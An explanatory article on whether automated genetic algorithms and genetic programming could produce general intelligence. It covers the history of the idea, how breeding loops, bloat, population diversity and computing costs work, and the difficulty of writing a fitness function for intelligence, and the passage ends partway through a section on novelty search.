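# Genetic algorithms as a route to artificial general intelligence: how evolutionary search could be automated and why it might be slow

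## What does it mean to evolve a general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. One proposal for building it is to imitate natural selection, which produced human intelligence without a designer. A computer would generate many candidate programs, test them, breed the ones that did best, discard the rest and repeat, all without human help. The main appeal is that nobody would have to understand intelligence first. But the method looks slow, since natural selection took billions of years across a whole planet to produce human intelligence.

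Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, define human-level AI in much the same way, as matching or exceeding people, because they think a machine exactly level with people at everything is unlikely. Software already beats people in many fields, so a machine that caught up in the rest would be ahead overall.

### The parts of an evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm is any search that repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. For example, a robot might stand on a floor of square tiles, with its charger six tiles east and six tiles north. The robot follows a list of twelve moves, each one tile north, south, east or west. This list, written as letters (such as EEEEEEWWWNNN), is the genome, the encoded form of a candidate. There are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible genomes. The fitness function automatically gives each candidate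 a score, called its fitness. Here the score is 12 minus the robot's final distance from the charger, counted in tiles along the grid and ignoring any obstacles. A robot that ends on the charger scores 12, and one that ends where it started scores 0.

A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that breeds a population of genomes, which might start as a hundred random strings. The computer scores every string, selects high scorers as parents, and makes new strings from them. One round of scoring, selection and breeding is called a generation.

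New strings arise in two ways. Mutation changes one parent's genome, usually at random. EEEEEEWWWNNN leaves the robot three tiles short in each direction and scores 6; turn one W into an N and the score rises to 8. Crossover makes a child by combining parts of two parents' genomes. The string NSNSEWNNNNNN wastes its first six moves going back and forth, and it also scores 6. Join the first half of EEEEEEWWWNNN to the second half of NSNSEWNNNNNN, though, and the child is EEEEEENNNNNN, which scores 12. (Most crossovers are less fortunate.)

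Researchers often picture such a search as a climb over a fitness landscape, a map of every possible genome in which similar genomes lie close together and height represents fitness. On the open floor, a search that changes one letter at a time can get from any string to the top without accepting a lower score. A short wall along the southern edge of the charger's tile changes this, because a robot moving north into it stays where it is. EEEEEENNNNNN now ends just below the charger and scores 11. Each of the 36 possible single-letter changes lowers the score to 10, so the string is a local optimum, better than all its near neighbours but not the best overall. EEEEENNNNNNE reaches the charger from the west and scores 12, but it differs in two letters, so a search that accepts only single-letter improvements cannot get there from EEEEEENNNNNN.

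Genetic programming is a genetic algorithm whose candidates are computer programs. With it, the robot might run an evolved rule such as "if something blocks the way, turn left" instead of a fixed list of moves. Evolution strategies are evolutionary algorithms that randomly perturb a model's numerical parameters, then shift the parameters towards the perturbations that scored well.

The two main alternatives to evolutionary search are gradient descent and deliberate design. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would most reduce the error, then makes those changes. Engineers use it to train neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters. It requires an error that varies smoothly with those numbers, so it can't be used on the robot's string of letters, where no move lies a little way between north and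 east. Mutation and selection still work there because they need only a score. In deliberate design, someone looks at the floor plan, notices the wall and writes down a route around it.

### Turing's child machine

People have compared making an intelligent machine to evolving one for almost as long as electronic computers have existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) asked how one might program a machine to do well in the imitation game, in which it has to pass for a person in conversation. He first considered designing the program directly, and guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits. Sixty people working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day could write that in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away.

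Turing wanted a quicker method than programming an adult mind, so he suggested writing a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that the child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. Turing likened this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection.

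He expected this to go faster than evolution for two reasons. He called survival of the fittest "a slow method for measuring advantages", and thought an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure them faster. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a way to fix it. For example, an experimenter who saw the robot stuck below the wall would change both letters at once.

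Turing thought a learning machine should probably include a random element, because a systematic search may have to check an enormous block of possibilities that contains no solution, while random guesses can land anywhere. He preferred random guessing when many different solutions would do.

Turing admitted that his evidence was thin. He had taught one child machine a few things, but by a method he thought too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. According to Muehlenbein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks*, Turing's contemporary John von Neumann doubted that learning from a teacher would produce artificial intelligence at all, and worked instead on self-reproducing automata, among other things. Turing's scheme also requires a person to judge each machine and think up the next change, which limits the search to that person's speed.

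### Urban's automated cycle

In the version that many general readers know, the process runs without a person. Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), an essay for his blog Wait But Why that Gizmodo republished, presented genetic algorithms as one of three common strategies for reaching AGI, alongside copying the brain and building a computer that does AI research on itself. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) wrote that Urban's two posts were probably among the previous decade's most-read introductions to the subject.

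In Urban's account, a group of computers attempts a set of tasks. The most successful breed with each other, each parent contributing half of its programming to a new computer, and the less successful are eliminated. After very many iterations, the computers improve. Urban says the hard part is "creating an automated evaluation and breeding cycle" so that the process can run on its own.

He expected slowness because evolution works over something like a billion years and engineers would like a result within a few decades. But he saw three ways of doing better:

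- Evolution has no foresight and produces more unhelpful mutations than helpful ones, whereas engineers could steer the changes.
- Evolution does not aim at intelligence, and an environment may even select against it, since a clever brain uses a lot of energy. Engineers could select for it directly.
- Evolution had to innovate in many other places to make intelligence possible, for instance in how cells produce energy. Engineers can plug the machine in.

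Urban had no doubt that people would be much faster than evolution, but he was unsure whether they would be fast enough to make the strategy viable.

The second and third advantages are sound within limits, and Shulman and Bostrom had already made both points. Urban's claim that engineers could steer the changes is less convincing. He wrote that only beneficial glitches and targeted tweaks would drive the process, but engineers seldom know beforehand which glitches are beneficial and need the fitness function to find out. Turing had made a more modest claim, that an experimenter who has found the cause of a fault can often guess the cure. This holds only where the experimenter understands the machine fairly well.

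Urban wrote that most models of how AGI will be reached involve an AI improving itself. Muehlhauser disagreed, and expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before the leading project reached AGI. If he is right, evolutionary search may turn out to be one of the tools engineers use rather than an unattended process that produces AGI by itself.

### From "evolution did it" to "so can we"

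The usual reason for expecting such a loop to reach general intelligence is that evolution has already produced it once. Some people conclude only that intelligence cannot be extremely hard to build, whatever the method. Others draw the stronger conclusion that a genetic algorithm on a fast enough computer would build it.

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) gave an early form of the weaker argument. He pointed out that intelligence had appeared in more than one branch of the animal kingdom. The large brains and imaging eyes of octopuses and squid evolved independently of those of vertebrates, and he described a film in which an octopus eventually pulls the cork from a sealed bowl to get at the lobster inside. Crows and ravens use different brain regions from mammals to do the same things. Moravec reasoned that if nature has made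 something, designing an equally good version is not impossibly difficult. He drew a comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and engineers far surpassed them within a few decades of the first aeroplanes.

Moravec thought AI was held back mostly by a lack of computing power. He estimated that the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. The computer scientist John McCarthy had already questioned this view in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), where he saw no guarantee that the existing ideas in AI would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power. That objection applies to any route to AI that needs ideas. Evolution had none, so whether the objection applies to evolutionary search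 depends on how much a genetic algorithm can find without them.

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, came closer to answering McCarthy. He wrote that natural intelligence had evolved in small steps through a chain of viable organisms, and that robots could follow the same path with "no great theories or insights". He was mostly describing engineers and companies improving commercial robots a little at a time, rather than genetic algorithms. They would use the history of vertebrate nervous systems as a guide and hand over more of the design search to computers as the computers got faster.

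The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the weaker argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do this, people can produce AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. He reasoned that evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have some of both, should be able to do it much faster. He also noted two possible objections, that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate.

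He listed artificial evolution as one possible route to AI, without concluding that AI would come that way. The others were emulating a brain neuron by neuron, programming an AI directly, and machine learning. He thought direct programming was unlikely to succeed but didn't rule out any of the rest. He also conceded that the pioneers of every method, including artificial evolution, had made optimistic predictions that failed.

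### The premises and the evidence they need

Shulman and Bostrom separated the two conclusions and wrote out what each requires. They call the stronger one the "argument from evolutionary algorithms". In paraphrase, it runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. Before long, people will have computers fast enough for genetic algorithms to repeat, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that the relevant natural selection carried out in our past.
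4. Therefore, before long, genetic algorithms will give results comparable to some of evolution's, human-level intelligence among them.

The weaker argument, which Shulman and Bostrom call the "argument from problem difficulty", starts from the same two premises but replaces the claims about computers with two about engineers: that if intelligence was non-hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers, and that engineers will probably eventually do anything that is not extremely difficult. This version does not depend on genetic algorithms. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evolution of intelligence shows that evolving it is one way to get it, but not whether it is the only way or the easiest.

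Shulman and Bostrom consider it well established that evolution produced human intelligence, and they grant that engineers will do what is not extremely difficult. The other premises need evidence.

Both arguments depend on the claim that intelligence was non-hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom use "non-hard" to mean roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so that intelligence develops on most planets with life. They also consider the alternative that workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and intelligence develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. (The robot's open floor is a small example of the first case, and its walled-off charger is an example of the second.) We can't infer from our own existence which case is true, because every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced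 intelligence on its own planet, however unlikely that was.

The claim about computers could in principle be tested by estimating how much computation would reproduce the relevant part of evolution, how fast computers will become, and how much of evolution's waste engineers could avoid. Shulman and Bostrom judged that simply re-running evolution would remain far out of reach even after another century of steady hardware improvement, and they found no good basis for estimating how much computation engineers could save. Without that estimate, the stronger argument from evolution is incomplete, which leaves only the weaker one.

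The weaker argument then needs separate support for the claim that what was not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. That support could come from the growth of human problem-solving skill, or from AI researchers' record of finding clever tricks. But such evidence has to come from outside evolutionary history, and enough of it would make the appeal to evolution unnecessary, because someone sufficiently confident in engineers would expect them to solve even problems that evolution could hardly ever solve.

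The argument also requires a suitable test to direct the optimisation, which the numbered premises leave implicit. The premise about computers concerns only the amount of optimisation. Natural selection tested organisms on survival and reproduction, so intelligence spread only where its benefits on those terms outweighed its drawbacks. A genetic algorithm that did as much optimisation as evolution, but with a poor fitness function, would produce programs that score very well on that function but need not be generally intelligent. To produce AGI this way, somebody has to supply a test that a computer can run unattended millions of times and that programs cannot pass without becoming more generally capable.

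## How does an automated breeding loop work?

Once somebody has supplied a fitness function, the rest of the loop is fairly easy to write. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, print a complete version in Java as an appendix. The steps are:

1. Choose an encoding, the form that every genome will take.
2. Create a first population, usually at random.
3. Run every candidate.
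4. Score what each one did.
5. Select parents, favouring the high scorers.
6. Cross some pairs of parents.
7. Mutate some of the genomes.
8. Replace the old population with the new one.
9. Stop if a candidate is good enough or time has run out. Otherwise go back to step 3.

The encoding limits what the search can find. For example, Poli and colleagues point out that programs built from x, 0, 1, 2 and the four arithmetic operations cannot express the exponential function exactly, so evolution could only approximate it. A person can include an existing program in the first population instead of generating every program at random, but if that program is much better than the random ones, its descendants may take over within a few generations.

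### One generation by hand

Suppose the goal is a string of eight ones, and fitness is the number of ones in the string. The first population is four random strings. In roulette-wheel selection, each string's chance of becoming a parent is its fitness divided by the total fitness of all four strings, which is 16 in this example.

| String | Genome | Score | Chance in each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
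| A | 11110011 | 6 | 37.5% |
| B | 00100111 | 4 | 25% |
| C | 10011010 | 4 | 25% |
| D | 01000001 | 2 | 12.5% |

Suppose the computer makes four draws for the next generation and gets A, B, C and A again. (D had a 59% chance of not being drawn.) It crosses A with B by cutting both in the middle and swapping the right-hand halves. This gives 11110111, which scores 7, and 00100011, which scores 3. It mutates C by flipping the second digit, giving 11011010 and raising the score from 4 to 5. It copies the second A unchanged. The average score has risen from 4 to 5.25, and the best from 6 to 7.

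The population gained five ones. Selection added four by drawing A twice and D never, and mutation added the other. Crossover added none, since A and B had ten ones between them and so do their children. It did, however, put seven of those ten into one string.

Crossover also can't put a digit in a position where neither parent has it. In the new population, only the mutated C has a one in fifth place. If that string leaves no descendants, crossover alone will never produce eight ones, and the search must wait for a mutation to put a one back in that position.

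### Breeding programs

Genetic programming follows the same steps, but its genomes are usually trees. Operations such as addition sit where the tree branches, and variables and constants sit at the tips. In their own worked example, Poli and colleagues look for a program that computes x² + x + 1. They add up each program's errors at 21 values of x between −1 and 1, so a lower total is better. Two of the random programs they start with are 1 + x·x, with a total error of 11.0, and (x + 1) − 0, with 7.7. Crossover picks a random subtree in each parent, marked here with square brackets, and swaps them:

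```
Parent 1: 1 + x·x            Parent 2: (x + 1) − 0

      +                            −
     / \                          / \
    1   *                       [+]  0
       / \                      / \
     [x]  x                    x   1

Child 1: 1 + (x + 1)·x       Child 2: x − 0

      +                            −
     / \                          / \
    1   *                        x   0
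       / \
      +   x
     / \
    x   1
```

At x = 1, both parents return 2, but the right answer is 3. Child 1 returns 3 and child 2 returns 1. Child 1 is x² + x + 1 rearranged, so its total error is zero. Child 2 is x, and its total error of 28.7 is worse than either parent's. Most systems keep only one child from each crossover, and which of these two is kept would be a matter of luck. Poli and colleagues contrived the draws so their example would succeed in one generation, and they warn that a real run may never find an exact solution. Mutation also works on trees, typically by replacing a random subtree with a newly generated one.

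The swap produces working programs because every subtree returns a number and every operation accepts one. Designers have to arrange this. They usually redefine division so that dividing by zero returns a fixed value, such as 1, and they might make a robot's forward move do nothing when it faces a wall. Alternatively, they can let faulty programs fail and give them a terrible score. But if most programs fail, they all get the same score, and selection has little basis for choosing among them.

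Ordinary programming languages offer no such guarantee. Orlov and Sipper (2013), in *Evolving unrestricted Java software with FINCH*, give the example of two short Java functions that compute factorials (the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n), one by calling itself and the other by using a loop. Splicing a piece of the second into the first gives a line that begins "if (n > = 1; for", which is not valid Java.

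Cutting only at grammatical boundaries prevents that kind of error but not others. Orlov and Sipper explain in *Flight of the FINCH through the Java Wilderness* that a grammatical child program may still read a variable before it has a value, store a decimal number where only whole numbers fit, or use a name that does not exist. Their system, FINCH, works on bytecode, the simpler instructions that a Java compiler produces. It checks whether the two chosen pieces are compatible and picks new ones if they aren't. With this check, 99 of 100 runs succeeded on a simple formula-fitting problem.

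Even a child that runs may be useless, because each half of a program relies on what the other half does. The first factorial function gets its answer by calling itself with a smaller number, and the second builds up a running product. A mixture of the two may run without errors but not compute a factorial. *Habitats* (2026), which describes a system for evolving reward programs, has a language model write the changes instead of splicing code at random, partly because random splicing often produces invalid or incoherent code.

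Small edits to a program often do no apparent harm. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made single random changes to 22 programs by deleting, copying or swapping pieces of existing code. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed all their tests. Most of these were presumably no better than the originals, but harmless changes can be useful later. When they planted bugs in eleven programs and bred harmless variants without testing for the bugs, for eight of the programs at least one variant happened to fix the bug.

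### Why evolved programs swell

The "− 0" in the second parent does nothing, and evolved programs tend to fill up with code like it. Researchers call this bloat, which Poli and colleagues define as growth in program size without a significant gain in fitness. In a demonstration in Reid's *Genetic Programming, Live* (2026), programs of more than a hundred nodes (operations, variables or constants) fit the data no better than a fifteen-node formula from fifty generations earlier. The growth can be fast. Langdon found in *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers* that, with ordinary subtree crossover, trees became about one level deeper each generation.

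One explanation is that useless code protects a program's descendants. Suppose two parents score equally well, but one has no useless code and the other contains a large subtree that the program multiplies by zero. A random crossover probably damages something important in the first parent, but in the second it probably falls in the useless subtree, so the child works as well as its parent. Programs with useless code therefore leave more working descendants, even though the fitness function doesn't reward that code. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, cite several studies in which crossover and mutation made programs worse more often than better, as this explanation requires. They add that useless code also makes a program harder to improve.

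Poli and colleagues give another explanation for bloat. Subtree crossover removes as much code as it inserts, on average, but it produces many tiny programs. These are too small to solve most problems, so selection discards them and the average size of the survivors goes up. Both explanations need selection as well as crossover, which fits an older finding that bloat disappears when selection ignores fitness. Poli and colleagues say that no single theory yet explains all the observations.

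Some growth in program size is useful. Kronberger, Winkler and colleagues (2013), in *On the Success Rate of Crossover Operators for Genetic Programming with Offspring Selection*, accepted a child only if it beat its better parent. Without a size limit, program trees grew exponentially and crossover kept producing better children easily, but successes became steadily rarer when size was limited. Larger children were apparently more likely to be improvements.

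In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) ran populations for up to 100,000 generations and found signs that bloat eventually reaches a limit. On one logic problem with only 65 possible scores, trees became so large that crossover could no longer disturb the part that affected fitness. Every tree then had the same fitness for many generations, so selection had no differences to act on. But *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019) reports that on a formula-fitting problem, where scores vary continuously, crossover still found improvements in bloated trees after many thousands of generations.

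The usual remedies are a maximum size and a fitness penalty for each node. In Reid's demonstration, a penalty of zero lets programs grow until they reach the size limit, and the largest penalty leaves a population of bare constants that fit the data very poorly. With a size limit, many systems keep the parent whenever a child is too big. According to Poli and colleagues, this gives extra copies to the parents most likely to have oversized children, so the population fills up with programs just under the limit. They suggest giving the oversized child a fitness of zero instead, or trying the crossover again.

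### Keeping the population varied

Selection reduces the variety that crossover needs. With roulette-wheel selection, copies of one exceptional candidate can fill most of the population almost at once. If string A had scored 60 instead of 6, it would have had an 86% chance of being picked in each draw.

Tournament selection is a gentler method in which the computer picks a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent. If it picks two different strings out of the four, A is in half of the possible pairs, so it wins half of the tournaments whether it scores 6 or 60. A weaker candidate can still become a parent if it is drawn only against weaker ones. This only delays the loss of variety, though. Poli and colleagues give a rule of thumb that with tournaments of size T, the whole population descends from one individual after about log_T(population) generations. That is ten generations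 for tournaments of two in a population of 1,024, and six for tournaments of ten in a population of a million.

Another method is to divide the population into "islands", separate subpopulations that exchange only a few candidates. If one island gets stuck on a local optimum, the others may be exploring elsewhere, and a migrant can bring in something new. Islands that exchange too many candidates behave like one big population. Poli and colleagues report that in one early system, the best rate for the problem at hand was for each island to exchange 2% of its population with its four neighbours. Users of genetic algorithms have also reported better results when the islands form a ring, so that each has only two neighbours.

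Islands are still in use. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that combines them with an archive of earlier candidates from which it can draw parents. The system also compares new programs with existing ones and can reject near-copies before evaluating them.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, a procedure that organises the archive by features the user chooses, other than fitness. For a robot body whose fitness is its speed, these might be height and weight. The computer divides the possible combinations into cells, such as "tall and light", and each cell holds the fastest robot of that kind found so far. At each step the computer picks a filled cell at random, makes a changed copy of the robot in it, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. The copy goes into the cell that matches its own features if that cell is empty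 or holds a slower robot. Otherwise the computer discards it.

This can get a search past a local optimum, because a candidate competes only with others in its cell. The robot from the previous section stopped below the wall with EEEEEENNNNNN and a score of 11. If each cell stands for the column of tiles where the robot finishes, EEEEENNNNNNN finishes one column short of the charger and scores only 10, but it can keep its place because it doesn't compete with strings that finish in the charger's column. Changing its last N to an E then takes the robot around the wall to the charger.

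Mouret and Clune found in preliminary experiments that MAP-Elites also tended to produce a better overall winner than methods that searched only for the winner. However, it takes more computation. Mouret (2018) notes in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that filling the map takes a large number of evaluations. Somebody also has to choose the features, and useful ones are much harder to identify for programs that might lead to general intelligence than for robot bodies.

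### Running without a person

An unattended loop needs more machinery than selection and breeding:

- a generator of variants, which may use crossover and mutation or a language model;
- an isolated place to run each candidate, with a time limit;
- a scorer that turns the candidate's behaviour into a fitness value;
- cheap early tests, so that weak candidates never reach the expensive ones;
- a record of every candidate's genome, score and parents;
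- a stopping rule.

Isolation matters because nobody has read the programs before they run. One might crash, use up all the memory or overwrite the record of scores. Others will never finish, and no general method can identify these in advance. A fixed time limit can stop them, but Orlov and Sipper point out that this is unreliable when the computer's workload varies, so the limit has to be wastefully long. Forcibly stopping a program can also endanger the application running it.

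Limiting the number of instructions or loop repetitions avoids the dependence on workload. Poli and colleagues also describe gentler ways to handle slow programs. One system pauses a program when its time runs out and restarts it only if it has to compete with a program that has had more time. Another gives every program the same time and accepts whatever answer each one has reached.

Quick early tests can save most of the testing time. Suppose a full test takes an hour, and a one-second test can eliminate 90% of candidates. A thousand candidates then need about 17 minutes of early tests and 100 hours of full tests, instead of 1,000 hours. The risk is that the early test eliminates a candidate that does badly at first but would have led to better ones later.

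For code, the first test can be whether the program compiles. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a language model writes C++ components for a processor simulator, and only 22% of its first attempts compiled. Sending the full error messages back to the model raised the rate to 73%, and telling the model to fix the errors without restructuring the program raised the rate to 88%. Without these repairs, the search would have used most of its attempts on programs that could not run.

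An evaluation does not always need every test case. Poli and colleagues observe that it serves mainly to decide whether a candidate will have offspring, and a fraction of the cases is often enough for that. Changing the fraction from one generation to the next also makes it harder for a candidate to take over the population by doing well on only a few cases. If each child has one parent, chosen in a tournament of two, about 13% of the population never enters a tournament, so a system that draws up the tournaments first can skip testing those candidates.

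The record of ancestry lets the loop return to an earlier candidate and lets a person trace where a useful change came from. According to course notes from the University of Virginia, AVO, a system that Nvidia introduced in March 2026, saves each successful version in the version-control software that programmers use, and a supervising program checks whether progress has stalled. AVO ran for seven days without human intervention, improving one piece of graphics-processor code.

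Deciding when to stop is easy if the fitness function has a known maximum, as in the eight-ones example. Otherwise, the computer usually runs for a fixed number of generations and returns the best candidate it has found. Poli and colleagues put the normal limit at ten to fifty generations, because most progress comes early and a run that hasn't found a solution by then probably won't in a reasonable time. A search for AGI would presumably have to run far longer, so researchers would need ways to tell whether it was still making slow progress or had stopped improving.

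### What the loop costs

To a first approximation,

total cost = population size × number of generations × cost of one evaluation.

Poli and colleagues break the last term down into the average program size times the number of test cases. If bloat doubles the size of the programs without improving them, each generation therefore takes about twice as much computation.

Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates in each of 10,000 generations, and each test takes one processor an hour. The search would take 10 million processor-hours, or more than 1,100 years on a single processor.

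The work within a generation is very easy to divide. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, call evolutionary computation "embarrassingly parallel", because no candidate's test depends on another's. With 1,000 processors, all 1,000 candidates can run their tests at once, and a generation takes an hour. But the next generation can't begin until this one has produced its parents, so 10,000 generations still take 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

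A million processors would not shorten this unless they could split up the individual tests. They could instead test a much larger population in the same time, or run many islands side by side. That might reduce the number of generations needed, but testing a thousand times as many candidates would not necessarily make the search a thousand times faster.

The calculation also assumes that every test takes an hour. In a strict generational loop, one three-hour test delays the next generation, because selection needs all the scores. An asynchronous loop avoids this wait by breeding from candidates that already have scores. The University of Virginia notes describe this arrangement in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 code-evolving system. Asynchronous breeding keeps the processors busy, but it still has to produce each parent before its child. If each ancestor must pass a one-hour test before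 it breeds, a program with 10,000 ancestors in a line takes at least 10,000 hours to produce.

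## How could a machine score general intelligence?

The fitness function is the hardest part of the breeding loop to automate. When the goal is a string of eight ones, the function takes one line of code, but nobody has written a fitness function for general intelligence. It would have to give useful scores to everything the search produces, from random code to near-human programs.

People can't score the candidates by hand. A judge working day and night, spending one minute on each candidate, would need 19 years to score 10 million.

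### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives an exact definition of what such a function might measure. It starts from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. The agent's universal intelligence is

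Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

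Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, which they regard as part of intelligence. An agent also needs to do well in many environments to score highly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can earn rewards in only one rather complex environment. A simple program that records which action earned a reward after each observation would score higher.

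No computer can calculate this score exactly. To find K, it would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that never finish. The sum also covers infinitely many environments.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a version that can run. It generates random programs in a tiny programming language and uses each one as an environment. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so the sampling supplies the weights and there is no need to calculate K, which avoids a lot of computation. An earlier test that did calculate complexity had to run over 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

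Even so, the approximation takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness used 10,000 sampled environments for most of their scores, and their longest trials lasted 100,000 rounds, or a billion rounds of interaction to score one agent. At that length the agents ranked in the expected order, from random behaviour at zero up to MC-AIXI, the most sophisticated learner. MC-AIXI was too slow to test on the full sample, and it lost its lead in shorter trials because it took longer to learn. A breeding loop that used short trials to save computation might therefore have discarded the best candidate.

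Two features of Legg and Veness's test would suit a genetic algorithm. Simple learners score higher than random agents, so early improvements would be visible in the scores. They also compare agents on the same sample of environments, which makes it less likely that a child outscores its parent because it was tested on easier ones.

However, the measure has weaknesses as a target. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Veness acknowledge this, noting that a language built around lists would favour agents that handle lists well. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* also objects that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex. Evolution could therefore keep raising the score by producing agents that are better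 at very simple environments.

### Could ARC-AGI be the fitness function?

People can also write the test problems. The best-known attempt to do this for general intelligence is the ARC-AGI series, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, which consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

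The program's score on each completed level is the squared ratio of the number of actions a typical successful person needed to the number the program needed. A program that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

When the foundation launched the games in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. All three also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 93% and 96% on ARC-AGI-2.

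These scores leave a fitness function almost no room to distinguish the best systems from better ones. ARC Prize also doesn't treat a top score as proof of AGI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it declined to call Astra, a slightly older model, AGI even though Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It reasoned that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, while the real world is much messier.

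Cost is another obstacle. One run of Astra through the 55 games that the foundation uses for such models cost about $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the settings. At the lower price, scoring 10 million candidates would cost $170 billion. The games run at more than a thousand frames a second, so nearly all the expense comes from running the model. Small programs would be far cheaper to test, but the cost would rise if the search produced large, capable ones.

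The score also depends on the setup that connects the candidate to the test. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar increase for an earlier model. An automated loop would have to use the same setup for every candidate, and might reject a good program because the setup didn't suit it.

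Finally, a program can score well through preparation that doesn't carry over to anything else. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves. Researchers it hired wrote supporting software for a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, the software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it.

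*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, achieved by systems built for such puzzles. ARC-AGI could help choose between fairly capable programs that score in the middle of its range, but an evolutionary search that selected only for ARC-AGI scores would probably produce specialists in ARC-AGI.

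### When the score is flat

A more basic problem for a search from scratch is that a test of general intelligence can't rank the earliest candidates. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to evolve human-level intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests and breeding from the best. Every bacterium scores zero, so selection has no differences to act on. The test becomes useful only when the candidates are roughly as intelligent as a human child, and by then most of the necessary evolution has already happened.

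ARC-AGI-3 is also nearly flat for random programs, because almost all of a random first population would score zero. The foundation designed it this way to prevent players from scoring well by luck. It checked that random play could not beat any level after the introductory one in a million steps, and it accepted a level only if a random player would solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts. A program that completed the first level of a five-level game using five times as many actions as a human would score less than 0.3%.

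The obvious remedy is to begin with easier tests and replace them with harder ones as the population improves. Whoever designs the tests then has to know which abilities lead to the next ones. This is possible for a robot learning to walk, which must first be able to stand, but nobody knows which abilities random code would have to develop, and in what order, to reach general intelligence.

### When the score is deceptive

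A deceptive fitness function scores some candidates higher than others, but selecting the higher scorers leads away from the best solution. Clune's example from technology is the microwave oven. Rewarding engineers for devices that heated food a little faster would not have produced it, because the invention came out of work on radar.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, measured the effect with simulated robots in two mazes. A small evolved neural network controlled each robot's turning and forward movement, using six distance sensors and four sensors that indicated the direction of the goal. The fitness function gave robots higher scores for finishing closer to the goal, measured in a straight line through any walls. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal where a robot could score well. In the hard maze, robots had to pass through areas with much lower scores to reach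 the goal.

Lehman and Stanley compared this with novelty search, a method they had introduced in 2008, which rewards robots for finishing somewhere new. The computer keeps an archive of earlier finishing points. A robot's score is the average distance from its own finishing point to the nearest few others, taken from both the archive and the current population:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × the sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours.

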